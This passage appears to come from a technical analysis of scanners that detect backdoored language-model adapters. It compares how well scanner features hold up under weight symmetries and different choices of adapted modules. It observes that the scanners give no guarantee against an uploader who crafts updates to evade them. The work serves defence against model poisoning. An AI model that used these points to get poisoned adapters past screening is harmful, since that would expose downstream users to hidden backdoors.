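One view is that invariance to M is enough for screening ordinary uploads. Random initialization in effect rotates each file's factors, but nothing comparable happens with G, because all adapters for a base model start from the same V₀ and O₀ with zero updates. A scanner that reads updates is therefore unaffected by the most common variation in practice, and the published scanners do well on familiar attacks without correcting for G.

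The other view is that invariance to M covers only the first of several equivalences. If two adapters produce the same model, scoring them differently is an error, whichever symmetry connects them. This can matter even without an attacker, since developers choose different modules to adapt. In the 2×2 example, a scanner that reads only the value projection would detect a change in one adapter and none in the other. But features with more invariances need the base weights or activations, and a feature that removes too much, such as QᵀK under RoPE, can discard differences in behaviour.

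For ordinary uploads that adapt the same modules, the first view is more convincing, because training does not initialize G randomly. But it does not support any guarantee against an uploader who chooses the update to evade the scanner. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT against such an uploader. None of the four published scanner projects uses per-head product differences, so whether these would improve detection is an open question.
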